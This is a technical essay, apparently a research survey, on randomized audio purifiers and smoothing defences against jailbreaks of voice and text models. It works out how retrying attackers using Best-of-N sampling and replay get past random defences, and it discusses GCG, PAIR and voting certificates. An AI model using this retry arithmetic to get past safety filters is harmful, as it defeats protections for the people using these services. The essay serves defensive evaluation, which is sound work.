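Suppose an optimized perturbation works 90% of the time on an unprotected model but only 20% of the time after a purifier applies a random transformation. If the attacker has only one attempt, the purifier helps the defender a great deal.

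A random purifier gives less protection if the attacker can retry. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time, almost as often as a single attempt without the purifier. A purifier that defeats the perturbation whatever settings it draws would not have this weakness, but it would still have to withstand an attacker who optimizes the perturbation against the whole range of settings.

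#### Replaying a plain request to a greedy model

Suppose a model uses greedy decoding and refuses a plain request. Without a purifier, it receives the same input on each of 500 replays, so it refuses every time, apart from the slight variation commercial services show even at temperature 0.

With a purifier under which 0.5% of draws lead to a harmful answer, the formula for N draws gives

1 − 0.995^500 = 92%.

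With the purifier, an attacker who can retry will probably succeed with a request that would otherwise almost certainly be refused. A test that sent each such request once would have measured a success rate of only 0.5%.

The purifier may also turn harmful answers into refusals. Suppose the model answers another request when it hears the original recording but refuses it on 90% of the purifier's draws. The attacker's chance of success on one attempt falls from 100% to 10%, but the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 96%. Against an attacker who can replay the recording many times, the purifier gives lasting protection only on requests that the model refuses on almost every draw.

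If the model samples its answers at random, an attacker can succeed by replaying the same request, even without a purifier. A request with a 0.2% chance of succeeding on each replay has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 replays. A purifier helps the attacker only if it raises the chance per replay, and it could lower that chance instead.

#### An attacker who already randomizes

A Best-of-N attacker applies a random transformation A to the recording x, and the purifier then applies its own, T. With q again standing for the chance that one specific recording gets a harmful answer, the attacker's chance per attempt is

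E[q(A(x))] without the purifier, and E[q(T(A(x)))] with it.

With or without a random purifier, the attacker gets a new random draw on every attempt. For a given request, the purifier's effect therefore depends only on whether adding its transformations to the attacker's raises or lowers the average chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is 1% without a purifier, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. A purifier that lowers the chance to 0.5% reduces this to 39%, and one that raises it to 2% increases it to 87%.

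A random purifier could help or hinder an attacker who can retry. Its changes, added to the attacker's, may make more of the recordings unintelligible, which wastes attempts. But a purifier that adds noise might raise the attacker's chance of success on a model like SALMONN-13B, which became much less safe when Cheng and colleagues added noise. If the attacker's settings already cover much the same range as the purifier's, the purifier may make no difference. The attacker can also respond by making smaller changes, or by sending the original recording and letting the purifier make all the changes.

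### The objection that attackers can randomize for themselves

Software for changing a recording's speed or pitch is free and easy to use, so critics of the argument can reply that the purifier gives attackers nothing they could not easily get without it.

This reply is largely right. The added harm is limited to replay and to attackers who can't alter the audio. Other attackers are in the same position as the Best-of-N attacker above, and a purifier may not help them at all.

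Perhaps few attackers are limited to replaying identical audio. Anyone who can upload a file can usually edit it first, and a person who repeats a request into a phone never produces the same waveform twice, because timing, pitch and background noise vary. The attacker therefore gets new versions even without a purifier, though probably over a narrower range than a purifier would cover.

The purifier also spares attackers from spending time editing the audio. They can submit clean speech, so a filter that checks for distorted audio before the purifier would find none. But a service can easily recognize repeated submissions of the same file.

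### Fresh noise and fixed noise in image classifiers

The closest experimental test of replay used images. Lucas and colleagues studied randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies several noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to compare the usual version of the defence, which adds new noise each time, with one that reuses the same noise.

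They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, then calculated how often the fixed and randomized versions of the defence would stay correct over repeated attempts. The fixed version's accuracy stayed the same because it always gives the same result for the same image. The randomized version's accuracy fell below that as the number of attempts grew. This happened at every number of copies per vote tested, including the 100 used by the defence's inventors.

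The images contained no optimized perturbation, so they are a fairly good parallel to plain harmful requests. In both cases, the attacker needs only one wrong decision and relies on the defence's randomness to produce it.

Let r be the chance that one random draw gives a safe result. If the defender makes a fresh draw for each attempt, the chance that all N attempts on an input give safe results is r^N. If the defender makes one draw in advance and keeps it, that chance is r however often the attacker tries, and r^N is never larger than r. For 1,000 requests that each have r = 0.995, about five would give an unsafe result with a single fixed draw, and about 918 would give at least one with 500 fresh draws per request.

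This advantage holds on average, but not for every input. Once the defender has made the fixed draw, the defence always fails on the five unlucky requests, and anyone who finds one can reuse it.

Hughes and colleagues found a similar contrast for spoken requests to Gemini, although they were not testing a defence. None of their 480 fixed combinations worked on more than 4% of the requests, while fresh draws eventually worked on more than half. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of a fixed setting, because the models sampled their answers at random and each fixed combination had only one attempt per request.

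Fixing the random draw could make optimized attacks easier, since the attacker has only one transformation to defeat. Lucas and colleagues tested this with attacks that used the defended model's gradients. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used at least five noisy copies of the input. The same was true of a defence that adds noise and then adjusts the image towards what a trained model scores as typical.

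DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, did lose robustness when its noise was fixed. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the denoising. That is a fair reading, but a loss of 21 percentage points is considerable. They recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it.

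### The case for randomized defences

Random transformations were first used as a defence on the theory that an attacker cannot prepare for a draw that has not happened yet. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed randomly resizing and padding images before classification, and reported success against every attack tested. The paper dismissed an attack covering many more of the possible draws as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that such an attack was possible by optimizing the perturbation over the whole distribution of transformations.

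A more general argument comes from game theory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model a contest between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who perturbs the inputs. They prove that, under the conditions of their game, a random mixture of two classifiers can always outperform any single classifier. An attack that fools one of the two classifiers tends to fail on the other, so it works only part of the time.

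The paper illustrates this with an example in which eight attacks work on an ordinary classifier. Retraining it on adversarial examples reduces the number to seven. Choosing between two classifiers with equal probability leaves two of the original attacks working every time and six working half the time. It also makes three new attacks work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5, the lowest of the three.

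The game allows one perturbation per input and scores it by its average success over the defender's random draw, so it does not account for retries. Pinot and colleagues model limits on queries as a penalty on how many inputs the attacker perturbs, not on how often the attacker tries each one.

In the example, the randomised defence does worse than either single classifier once the attacker can retry. With two attempts per attack, each of the nine uncertain attacks has a 75% chance of succeeding, so the expected number of successes rises to 8.75, more than for either single classifier. With unlimited attempts, all 11 attacks succeed. The theorem is still correct when each attack gets one attempt, but a user trying to jailbreak a voice model can usually retry.

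In experiments on CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on adversarial examples. The mixture used its second classifier 20% of the time, so an attack that fooled only that classifier would have a 20% chance of working on one attempt, but an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) also favours judging a random defence by its average. It treats the classifier's average output over many draws as the real decision, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes that decision. This is reasonable if the defender computes the average before deciding, as a voting defence approximately does. But it overstates the security of a purifier that makes one draw and lets the model answer.

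The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a success. An attacker who aims a hidden command at one person's assistant needs it to work at that moment, so the right measure is the average success rate over the purifier's random draws. An account holder who wants a harmful answer can retry, and needs only one success in N attempts.

### The trade-off between protection and stability

Randomized defences also have a problem that does not depend on retries. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random changes to the input protect a model only to the extent that they disturb its output. A purifier therefore gives no protection if the model's output is the same whatever the purifier does.

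They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, centred on −1 and +1, that a classifier separates by sign. The defence adds a random amount, averaging 1, to each number. The table gives the results of their formulas for an attacker who can move each number by 0.5. Each class and the random amount have a standard deviation of 1.

| Version | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive attack |
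|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier adjusted to the average shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column is Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. It improves when the defence adds the random amount, even though the classifier then gets fewer numbers right with or without an attack. Making the classifier accurate again removes the improvement. A purifier that makes a voice model recognise requests less accurately could look effective for the same reason.

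Experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. BaRT defends an image classifier by applying many random changes in a row to each image, much as a bundle of audio transformations does to a recording. Gao and colleagues tested versions with up to six changes. After they trained the classifier on the altered images, its accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks on it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

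Many randomized defences were weak enough to break without a special attack. Gao and colleagues retested five that earlier researchers had broken by averaging over random draws. Ordinary attacks without the averaging succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when they used more steps or smaller ones. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long attack averages over the draws anyway.

BaRT, which uses 25 kinds of transformation, went unbroken for three years, until *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) broke it. The paper warns that earlier tests of such defences could mislead because many of the transformations have no usable gradient. A complicated purifier may therefore seem secure mainly because it is hard to test.

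There is less evidence on audio, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks a defence for speech recognizers and similarly concludes from it that adding randomness seldom helps a defence that has no principled reason to use it.

Random changes can still hinder attackers who don't know the defence well. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that a randomized image filter resisted attackers with partial knowledge better than the fixed version did. Gao and colleagues agree that randomness hinders attackers who can make few queries, because it adds noise to the feedback they use to improve a perturbation. This matters for closed voice models, whose gradients attackers can't compute. The noise doesn't protect against plain requests, since a Best-of-N attacker doesn't use feedback from failed attempts.

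If a model refuses a request in every version the purifier can produce, an attacker gains nothing by replaying it, but a purifier that leaves answers this stable is also ineffective against optimized audio. If the model's answers vary with the random draw, the purifier may disrupt optimized audio, but replaying a request may also get it past a refusal. The ideal purifier would change the model's response to adversarial inputs but not to plain speech, which Gao and colleagues name as one goal for future defences. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), their summary of the paper, recommends using randomness differently rather than abandoning it. One suggestion is to split a task such as spotting a spoken keyword into parts that use different sound frequencies, so that an attacker has to defeat each part separately. It is not obvious how to split the decision to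 refuse a request in this way.

### Choosing when to draw

An operator can keep the transformations and change only how often the purifier draws new settings. The table compares three options for a model that uses greedy decoding.

| Purifier settings | Exact replay | Slightly altered copy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for every request | New draw | New draw | The purifier searches on the attacker's behalf |
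| Determined by the recording | Same result | New draw | Tiny edits restore the search |
| One secret setting for all requests | Same result | Same setting, so only the attacker's own changes count | The attacker has one setting to discover and defeat |

The purifier can tie the draw to the recording by choosing its settings with a number computed from the audio file and a secret key. The same file then always gets the same settings, so replaying it helps an attacker no more than it would without a purifier. An optimized perturbation still has to work over a range of settings, because the attacker does not know which ones a file will get. If the settings depended on the file alone, an attacker with a copy of the purifier could work them out in advance and look for a file that gets favourable ones.

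The weakness is that an attacker can get a new draw by changing one sample inaudibly, since this produces an unrelated number. Speech through a microphone never repeats exactly, so each attempt would also get a new draw. If the operator chose the settings from a transcript instead, an attacker would have to change the words or cause a transcription error to get a new draw. But this requires transcribing the request first, and adding "please" would be enough to change the draw.

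If the operator uses one secret setting for all requests, an attacker who retries gets no new random draws from the purifier. The operator can also measure how that setting affects refusals and reject it if it makes the model less safe, whereas a random purifier may use settings that nobody has tested. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed a hidden, key-protected processing step of this kind for image classifiers.

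Keeping the setting secret may be difficult. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that attackers can often estimate a processing step because there are few common choices. Audio settings have to keep speech intelligible, which leaves fewer to guess among. Once an attacker finds the setting, a perturbation made for it may work on every user of the service. The paper proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before the model sees it. That would not suit an existing voice model, which learned from ordinary speech, because the encrypted audio would be noise to it.

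A compromise is to use a few secret settings. The DiffPure results suggest that three settings could be nearly as hard to attack as fresh draws, although an attacker who knew all three might do better by optimizing against them together. An attacker who replayed exactly the same request would get at most three different results. If each setting had a 0.5% chance of breaking a request, the chance that at least one would break it is about 1.5%, compared with 92% over 500 fresh draws.

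The operator could also change a single setting from time to time. Gao and colleagues note that attackers can work out a hidden processing step from a model's responses unless the randomization changes over time. With one change a day, an attacker who relies on replay would need 500 days to get 500 draws. But until the next change, any recording that works would keep working for everyone who has a copy.

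## Deciding by several random copies instead of one

If a purifier applies only one random transformation per attempt, an attacker can retry until one fails to stop the attack. Smoothing removes this weakness by making several randomly transformed copies of each recording, running the model on all of them and combining the results into one decision. The transformations are still chosen afresh on each attempt, but the attacker now needs an attempt in which most or all of the copies get a harmful answer.

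### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea from research on image classifiers to written prompts. The defence makes up to about 20 copies of a prompt and randomly inserts or replaces a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. The judge can be a second language model or a search for certain phrases. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the answers that was not labelled a jailbreak.

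If a defender's judge reliably recognised harmful answers, the defender could block them without a vote. Voting is more useful when the judge can detect only refusals. The defender then can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one, and has to apply the same voting rule to every request.

The defence worked very well against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to a request. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on the open model Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The rule is strict with two copies, because "more than half" then means both. With more than six copies, the success rate was below 1% on both models.

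Results were less consistent against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The edits also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

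Randomly changing the letters of a request can also be an attack, as in the text experiments by Feng, Liu and colleagues. SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt, including the request, so given a plain harmful request, it produces much the same kind of altered versions as an attacker would. But the defence fails only if most versions jailbreak the model, whereas the attack succeeds if any one does.

### The arithmetic of five copies

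Let c be the chance that one random copy of a recording gets a harmful answer. If a system makes five independent copies and answers when at least three of them get an answer, the chance of a harmful answer on one attempt is

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵.

When c is 10%, this comes to 0.86%. The table compares this majority vote with stricter rules and with a purifier that makes a single copy. "Even odds" means the number of attempts an attacker needs to have at least a 50% chance of succeeding. The last column assumes that each copy of a harmless request gets an answer 95% of the time.

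| The system answers if | Harmful answer per attempt, c = 10% | Attempts for even odds, c = 10% | Harmful answer per attempt, c = 60% | Harmless requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only copy gets an answer | 10% | 7 | 60% | 5% |
| At least three of five do | 0.86% | 81 | 68% | 0.1% |
| At least four of five do | 0.05% | 1,507 | 34% | 2.3% |
| All five do | 0.001% | about 69,000 | 8% | 23% |

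A majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. When copies usually get a refusal, the vote makes refusal more likely, and it also recovers nearly all of the harmless requests that a single copy would have lost. When c is above 50%, the vote favours the attacker, which is why it raises the chance of success from 60% to 68%. An attacker with optimized audio therefore needs a perturbation that survives somewhat more than half of the transformations, rather than all of them.

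When c is small, the formula is close to 10c³, so halving c cuts the chance of a harmful answer to about an eighth. Voting is therefore most effective on requests that the model would nearly always refuse after random purification. In the earlier example of 500 replays to a greedy model, a majority vote over five copies would cut the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 0.06%.

Voting slows an attacker who retries but doesn't stop them. At c = 10%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts against the majority vote still has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues also found that voting became less effective against repeated attempts when they used it to classify images.

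Requiring all five copies to get an answer gives far more protection, but few services could accept losing 23% of harmless requests. Requiring four of five is a reasonable compromise on these numbers. Under any of the three rules, the operator runs the model five times for every request. The system also can't start speaking until it has enough of each answer to judge, which is a problem in a live conversation.

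The judge can also distort the vote. Robey and colleagues found that when they changed many characters, the model often replied that the question was a meaningless series of words, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak. A voice model that can't make out a heavily altered recording could cause the same error, because a judge that looks only for refusals would count its reply as a vote in favour of answering.

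### Copies that fail together

The table assumes that c is the same on every attempt. But all five copies of a recording share its words, its voice and any changes the attacker has made, so some recordings may get an answer on nearly every copy and others on almost none.

Suppose an attacker sends a new version of a request each time. For one version in 20, each random copy has a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer, and for the other 19 the chance is just under 6%. The average is still 10%, but the majority vote lets through 5.1% of attempts instead of 0.86%, and the attacker has an even chance of succeeding after 14 attempts instead of 81. With the unanimity rule, reaching an even chance takes 24 attempts instead of about 69,000. If one version in ten got a harmful answer on every copy and the rest on none, neither rule would help.

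Real recordings seem to vary in how reliably they work. In replay tests by Hughes and colleagues, a few of the successful recordings worked often, but most hardly ever did. A majority vote would probably stop most of these recordings, but not those few. However, the researchers replayed the same audio without transforming it again, so their results are only an indirect guide to how a vote over transformed copies would go.

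Research on text has found that copies can fail together. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested six defences on six open text models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For the voting defences, it used 100 prompts that rely on role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. These prompts differ from plain harmful requests, but in both the harm is in the meaning, so there is no fragile string to break.

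Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The table shows the results when three voting defences altered the prompts.

| Defence | Average success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic Smoothing, 7 copies | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
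| Self-Denoised Smoothing, 7 copies | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |

Semantic Smoothing replaces character edits with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed it because character edits reduced performance on ordinary prompts too much. In the audit, the copies of a given prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, so a vote added little over using a single copy.

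Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of a prompt's words and has the model fill them in. It halved the attack success rate on Granite, a drop too large to put down to chance, but the rate on Phi-4 rose. The same audio edit can also make one model safer and another less safe.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's edits made Phi-4 less safe because they disrupted the surface features of the text that the model's refusals depended on, but left the harmful meaning intact. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A rise from 24% to 38% would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but this was the largest rise among 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for that. The audit also did not test a single altered copy, so it can't separate the effect of the edits from that of the vote. Its prompts were not adapted to the defences, and it did not test retries.

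### What a certificate guarantees

Some smoothing defences come with a certificate, a proof that the system's decision will stay the same as long as an attack meets stated conditions. The proof does not cover jailbreaks that fall outside those conditions.

SmoothLLM's certificate applies to an optimized string that is "k-unstable". *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates this condition as the jailbreak failing for every string that differs from the original in k or more places. The proof calculates the probability that a random copy changes at least k characters of the string, and from that the probability that most copies will be safe.

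The GCG prompts for Llama 2, for example, averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the optimized string. Replacing 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the string. If changing five characters in the string is enough to break the attack, about 99% of copies will be safe, and the vote will almost never be wrong.

A plain harmful request has no optimized string, so k is undefined for it. The proof assumes that the model will refuse once the string is broken, but the model may not refuse an altered version of a plain request.

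Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, published in May, prove a more general result that does not mention strings. A vote over N copies ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy gets a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N).

To guarantee that a vote of ten copies ends in refusal at least 95% of the time, the bound requires each copy to get a refusal at least 89% of the time. For five copies, it requires more than 100%, which is impossible. Yet an exact calculation shows that five copies with a 90% chance of refusal each make the vote end in refusal 99.1% of the time. The bound is far too cautious for small votes, although Lin and colleagues call it tight.

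A bigger limitation is that an operator can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular request meets the condition. Lin and colleagues connect the condition with the strength of the edits by assuming that stronger edits make refusals more likely. That is reasonable for optimized strings, but it would be false for a plain spoken request to a model like SALMONN-13B, which refused less often when Cheng and colleagues added noise.

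An operator can estimate the refusal rate by making many copies of a request, but a vote among only a few copies gives little information about that rate. Pratap and colleagues calculate that an operator needs at least six copies, all with the same result, to be 95% confident that most possible copies would give that result.

### A certificate for a speech model

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) applies smoothing to a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The method adds random noise to the encoder's output vectors just before the system converts them into codes for the language model. The certified version draws the noise 1,000 times and takes the most common decision.

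The certificate rests on a standard result about normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common decision wins at least a share p of the draws, no change to the vectors smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that decision. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, and the size of the change is measured relative to the shape of the noise. At p = 50%, the certified distance is zero. At 90%, it is 1.28σ.

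The number of draws limits the certified distance. Even if all 1,000 draws agree, we can be confident only that p is at least about 99.3%, so with σ = 0.25 the certified distance can't exceed 0.616. Shamsaie and Modarressi certified 47% of decisions at a distance of 0.5.

Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that this guarantee covers perturbations up to about 26 dB below the masking threshold, the level at which the surrounding speech hides a sound. The attacks they tested ranged from 20 dB below the threshold to the threshold itself, so the guarantee covers none of them. They acknowledge this and describe the guarantee as a floor.

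A more basic problem for plain requests is that the certificate guarantees that a decision will stay the same, whether or not it was safe. If most noisy copies of a harmful request get an answer, the certificate guarantees that nearly identical recordings will get one too. The versions that a Best-of-N attacker sends are also unlikely to fall within the certified distance, since even a 1% change of speed moves almost every sample in the recording.

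Shamsaie and Modarressi add noise during training, but the version meant for deployment uses neither noise nor voting. They tested it against an attack that plays an optimized jailbreak sound before a spoken harmful request. When attackers knew the defence and had full access to the model, it cut their success rate from 76.2% to 9.1%. Smoothing the incoming audio, one of the methods they compared it with, left the rate at 24.4% and raised the word error rate from 7.4% to 9.8%.

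Training with noise also avoids part of the retry problem, because replaying a recording does not give the attacker a new random draw from the defence. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested it against optimized sounds, with five fresh starts of the optimization, but not against repeated plain requests or Best-of-N sampling. Their results therefore don't show whether the training makes refusals more stable when somebody changes the speed or pitch of a request.

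### Which answer to return

Once the copies have voted, the system still has to choose an answer, and this choice affects how much retrying can help an attacker.

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selects the most typical of ten answers, one to the original image or recording and nine to noisy copies of it. It converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into two groups by similarity, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

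Feng and colleagues list SmoothGuard among defences for voice models, but Su and colleagues tested it only on images and left audio to future work. Su and colleagues paired typed harmful requests with an adversarial image computed in advance. SmoothGuard cut the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every test used ten copies, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from voting and how much from the noise. They did not test retries.

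Both SmoothGuard and SmoothLLM can return an answer that the model gave to an altered copy of the request. They can therefore return a harmful answer to a plain request that the model would refuse, if the model gives harmful answers to enough of the altered copies.

Lin and colleagues' method makes random changes to the characters and words of each copy of the question, then rewrites the result as normal text by correcting, translating or paraphrasing it. If the model refuses most of the copies, the system returns one of the refusals, and if it answers most of them, the system returns the model's answer to the original question.

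Under this rule, the random copies can block an answer but never produce one, because the final answer comes from the unaltered recording. Applied to audio, the rule would remove the specific harm of a random purifier. If a model with greedy decoding refuses a recording, replaying it would not help the attacker, however the copies vote. A Best-of-N attacker would succeed no more often than with no defence, because each version they send has to work on the undefended model and also pass the vote.

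The method also did well on text. Its best version, with ten copies, reduced GCG's success rate to 1% or less on all three open models tested. Against attacks in ordinary language, the protection was again only partial. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 20% on Vicuna and from 56% to 12% on GPT-3.5. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, fell from 60% to 38% on Qwen2.5 and from 64% to 31% on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's accuracy at following ordinary instructions dropped only from 38.1% to 36.7%, whereas SmoothLLM lowered it to 19.8%. But these are small or old models. Ten copies also took 7.7 seconds per prompt instead of 0.7, which would be too slow for conversation unless the copies ran in parallel.

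Of the four recent papers, the one by Lin and colleagues came closest to testing retries. They ran PAIR directly against the defended models, so it could revise its prompts after each refusal. Its success rate rose only slightly, from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. This is encouraging, but PAIR changes the wording each time, and they did not repeatedly resend the same prompt to get new random draws.

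An attacker could still get past this defence by resending a recording that the model would answer if it were unaltered. Suppose the model answers a harmful request as recorded, but answers only 10% of its altered copies. A majority vote over five copies will block the request on most attempts, but the attacker will have a 50% chance of getting an answer within 81 attempts.

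## Testing a randomized defence and limiting retries

The odds in these examples depend on assumed success rates. No published study appears to have measured the real rates by testing a random audio purifier against Best-of-N sampling. Feng and colleagues tested Best-of-N against two other defences, but not against a purifier.

### The nearest test, on text

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a text defence that also makes a new safety decision on every attempt. SAGE tells a model to assess a request before answering it, so a single randomly sampled reply contains both the assessment and the answer. The researchers made 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests.

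On the open model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, but 12 of the 100 requests still got at least one harmful answer. Llama Guard 3, a separate screening classifier, stopped 95.6% of attempts, and 10 requests got at least one harmful answer. The difference of two requests may be chance. Judged by single attempts alone, SAGE would seem about 20 times safer, because roughly 20 attempts succeeded against it and roughly 440 against the classifier.

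Zhang and colleagues then removed the random sampling from the models. The number of requests lost fell by a much larger percentage under SAGE than with no defence, with a difference of 29 to 82 percentage points across the four models. For a defence that leaves the assessment to a separate model with fixed output, the difference was −5 to 25 points. This suggests that much of SAGE's weakness came from making a new decision each time, as a random purifier does.

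Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, though they did not measure the added delay or the effect on harmless requests. In a voice system, the screening classifier would have to come before the randomized purifier, because otherwise it would receive a different version of the audio each time an attacker replayed a request. The drawback is that any optimized perturbation would reach the classifier intact.

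### Three factors

A test of a random purifier should vary the input (a plain harmful request or optimized audio), the purifier (off, one fixed setting or a new random setting for each attempt) and the number of attempts (1, 20 or 500). Every condition should use the same harmful requests.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Purifier off and fixed setting, 1 attempt | The effect of changing the sound |
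| Purifier off, 1 and 500 attempts | What resending achieves without a purifier |
| Fixed setting and fresh draws, 500 attempts | The effect of drawing again on each attempt |
| Purifier off and fresh draws, 500 attempts | The net effect on an attacker who retries |

For the fixed condition, the tester can draw one setting per request and keep it for all 500 attempts, which averages the results over many settings without requiring more attempts. Fixed and fresh settings should then give about the same result on the first attempt, so a large difference would suggest a mistake in the test. An operator who plans to use a single setting for everyone should test that setting on all the requests, because results can differ sharply between settings.

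The optimized audio should include a version computed against the purifier's whole range of settings, because a perturbation computed without the purifier makes the defence look stronger than it is. The test should also apply the attacker's random changes to plain requests and then pass them through the purifier, to cover a Best-of-N attacker who does not rely on replay.

A random purifier helps if, over the number of attempts a real attacker could make, optimized audio succeeds less often and plain requests succeed no more often than they would with the purifier off. If the benefit appears only at one attempt, the purifier protects only against attackers who can't retry. If a fixed setting stops optimized audio equally well and lets fewer plain requests succeed, the operator has no reason to randomize it.

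### Why the purifier-off condition needs 500 resends too

Suppose that without a purifier, 5% of plain requests get a harmful answer on the first attempt and 35% do within 500 attempts. If 36% do within 500 attempts with a purifier, the purifier has added only one percentage point. The other 30 points of the rise from 5% come from resending the requests.

Resending the same request can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered written requests to Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8. None got a harmful answer on a single attempt. With 100 attempts each, half did, according to a language model following detailed grading instructions. Llama 2-7B is old and small, but the result shows that a tester could wrongly blame a purifier for many harmful answers that come from resending alone.

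The test should use the same temperature as the service. A second run with greedy decoding is a useful control, because the results without the purifier should then hardly change with the number of attempts.

### One run for every number of attempts

Testers don't need separate runs for 1, 20 and 500 attempts if they store all 500 answers to each request and don't stop at the first success. If k of M stored answers are harmful, the chance that N of them picked at random include at least one harmful answer is

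1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues average this over all requests. For a request with 5 harmful answers in 500, the formula gives 1% for one attempt, 18.5% for 20 and 100% for 500.

The result describes an attacker's retries only if the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of their experiment failed this condition. The prompt was fixed and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. They now recommend counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. A low figure may mean that the attempts did not differ, although a defence that always returns the same refusal also produces one. For a purifier, the tester should also compare the purified recordings, because a program that resets its random number generator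 on every request would repeat the same draw without anyone noticing.

Testing 100 requests with the two inputs and three purifier conditions requires 300,000 answers. Feng and colleagues' equipment took about three seconds to produce and grade an answer, so at that speed the test would take ten and a half days, or less on several machines. A success rate near 20% would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Comparing the same requests across conditions reduces the uncertainty about differences, but finding a small effect would take more requests.

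### Grading errors add up

Over 500 attempts, even rare false flags can distort the results. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, the share of requests it wrongly marks as broken is 2% after 20 attempts and

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

after 500. On a graph, these errors would look like a successful attack. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the share smaller, but a tester can't count on that.

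Nguyen and colleagues' results from repeated attempts show this problem. On single attempts against Llama 2, the success rate was 0% with all three automatic graders. After 100 attempts, it was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using a language model with detailed instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated a rate of about 42%. Some of the answers flagged as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

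When each request is tried 500 times, keeping false marks below 1% of requests means the grader can wrongly flag only about one safe answer in 50,000. To confirm such a low rate in advance, the grader would have to judge roughly 150,000 safe answers without an error. It is more practical for people to check the answers the grader flags.

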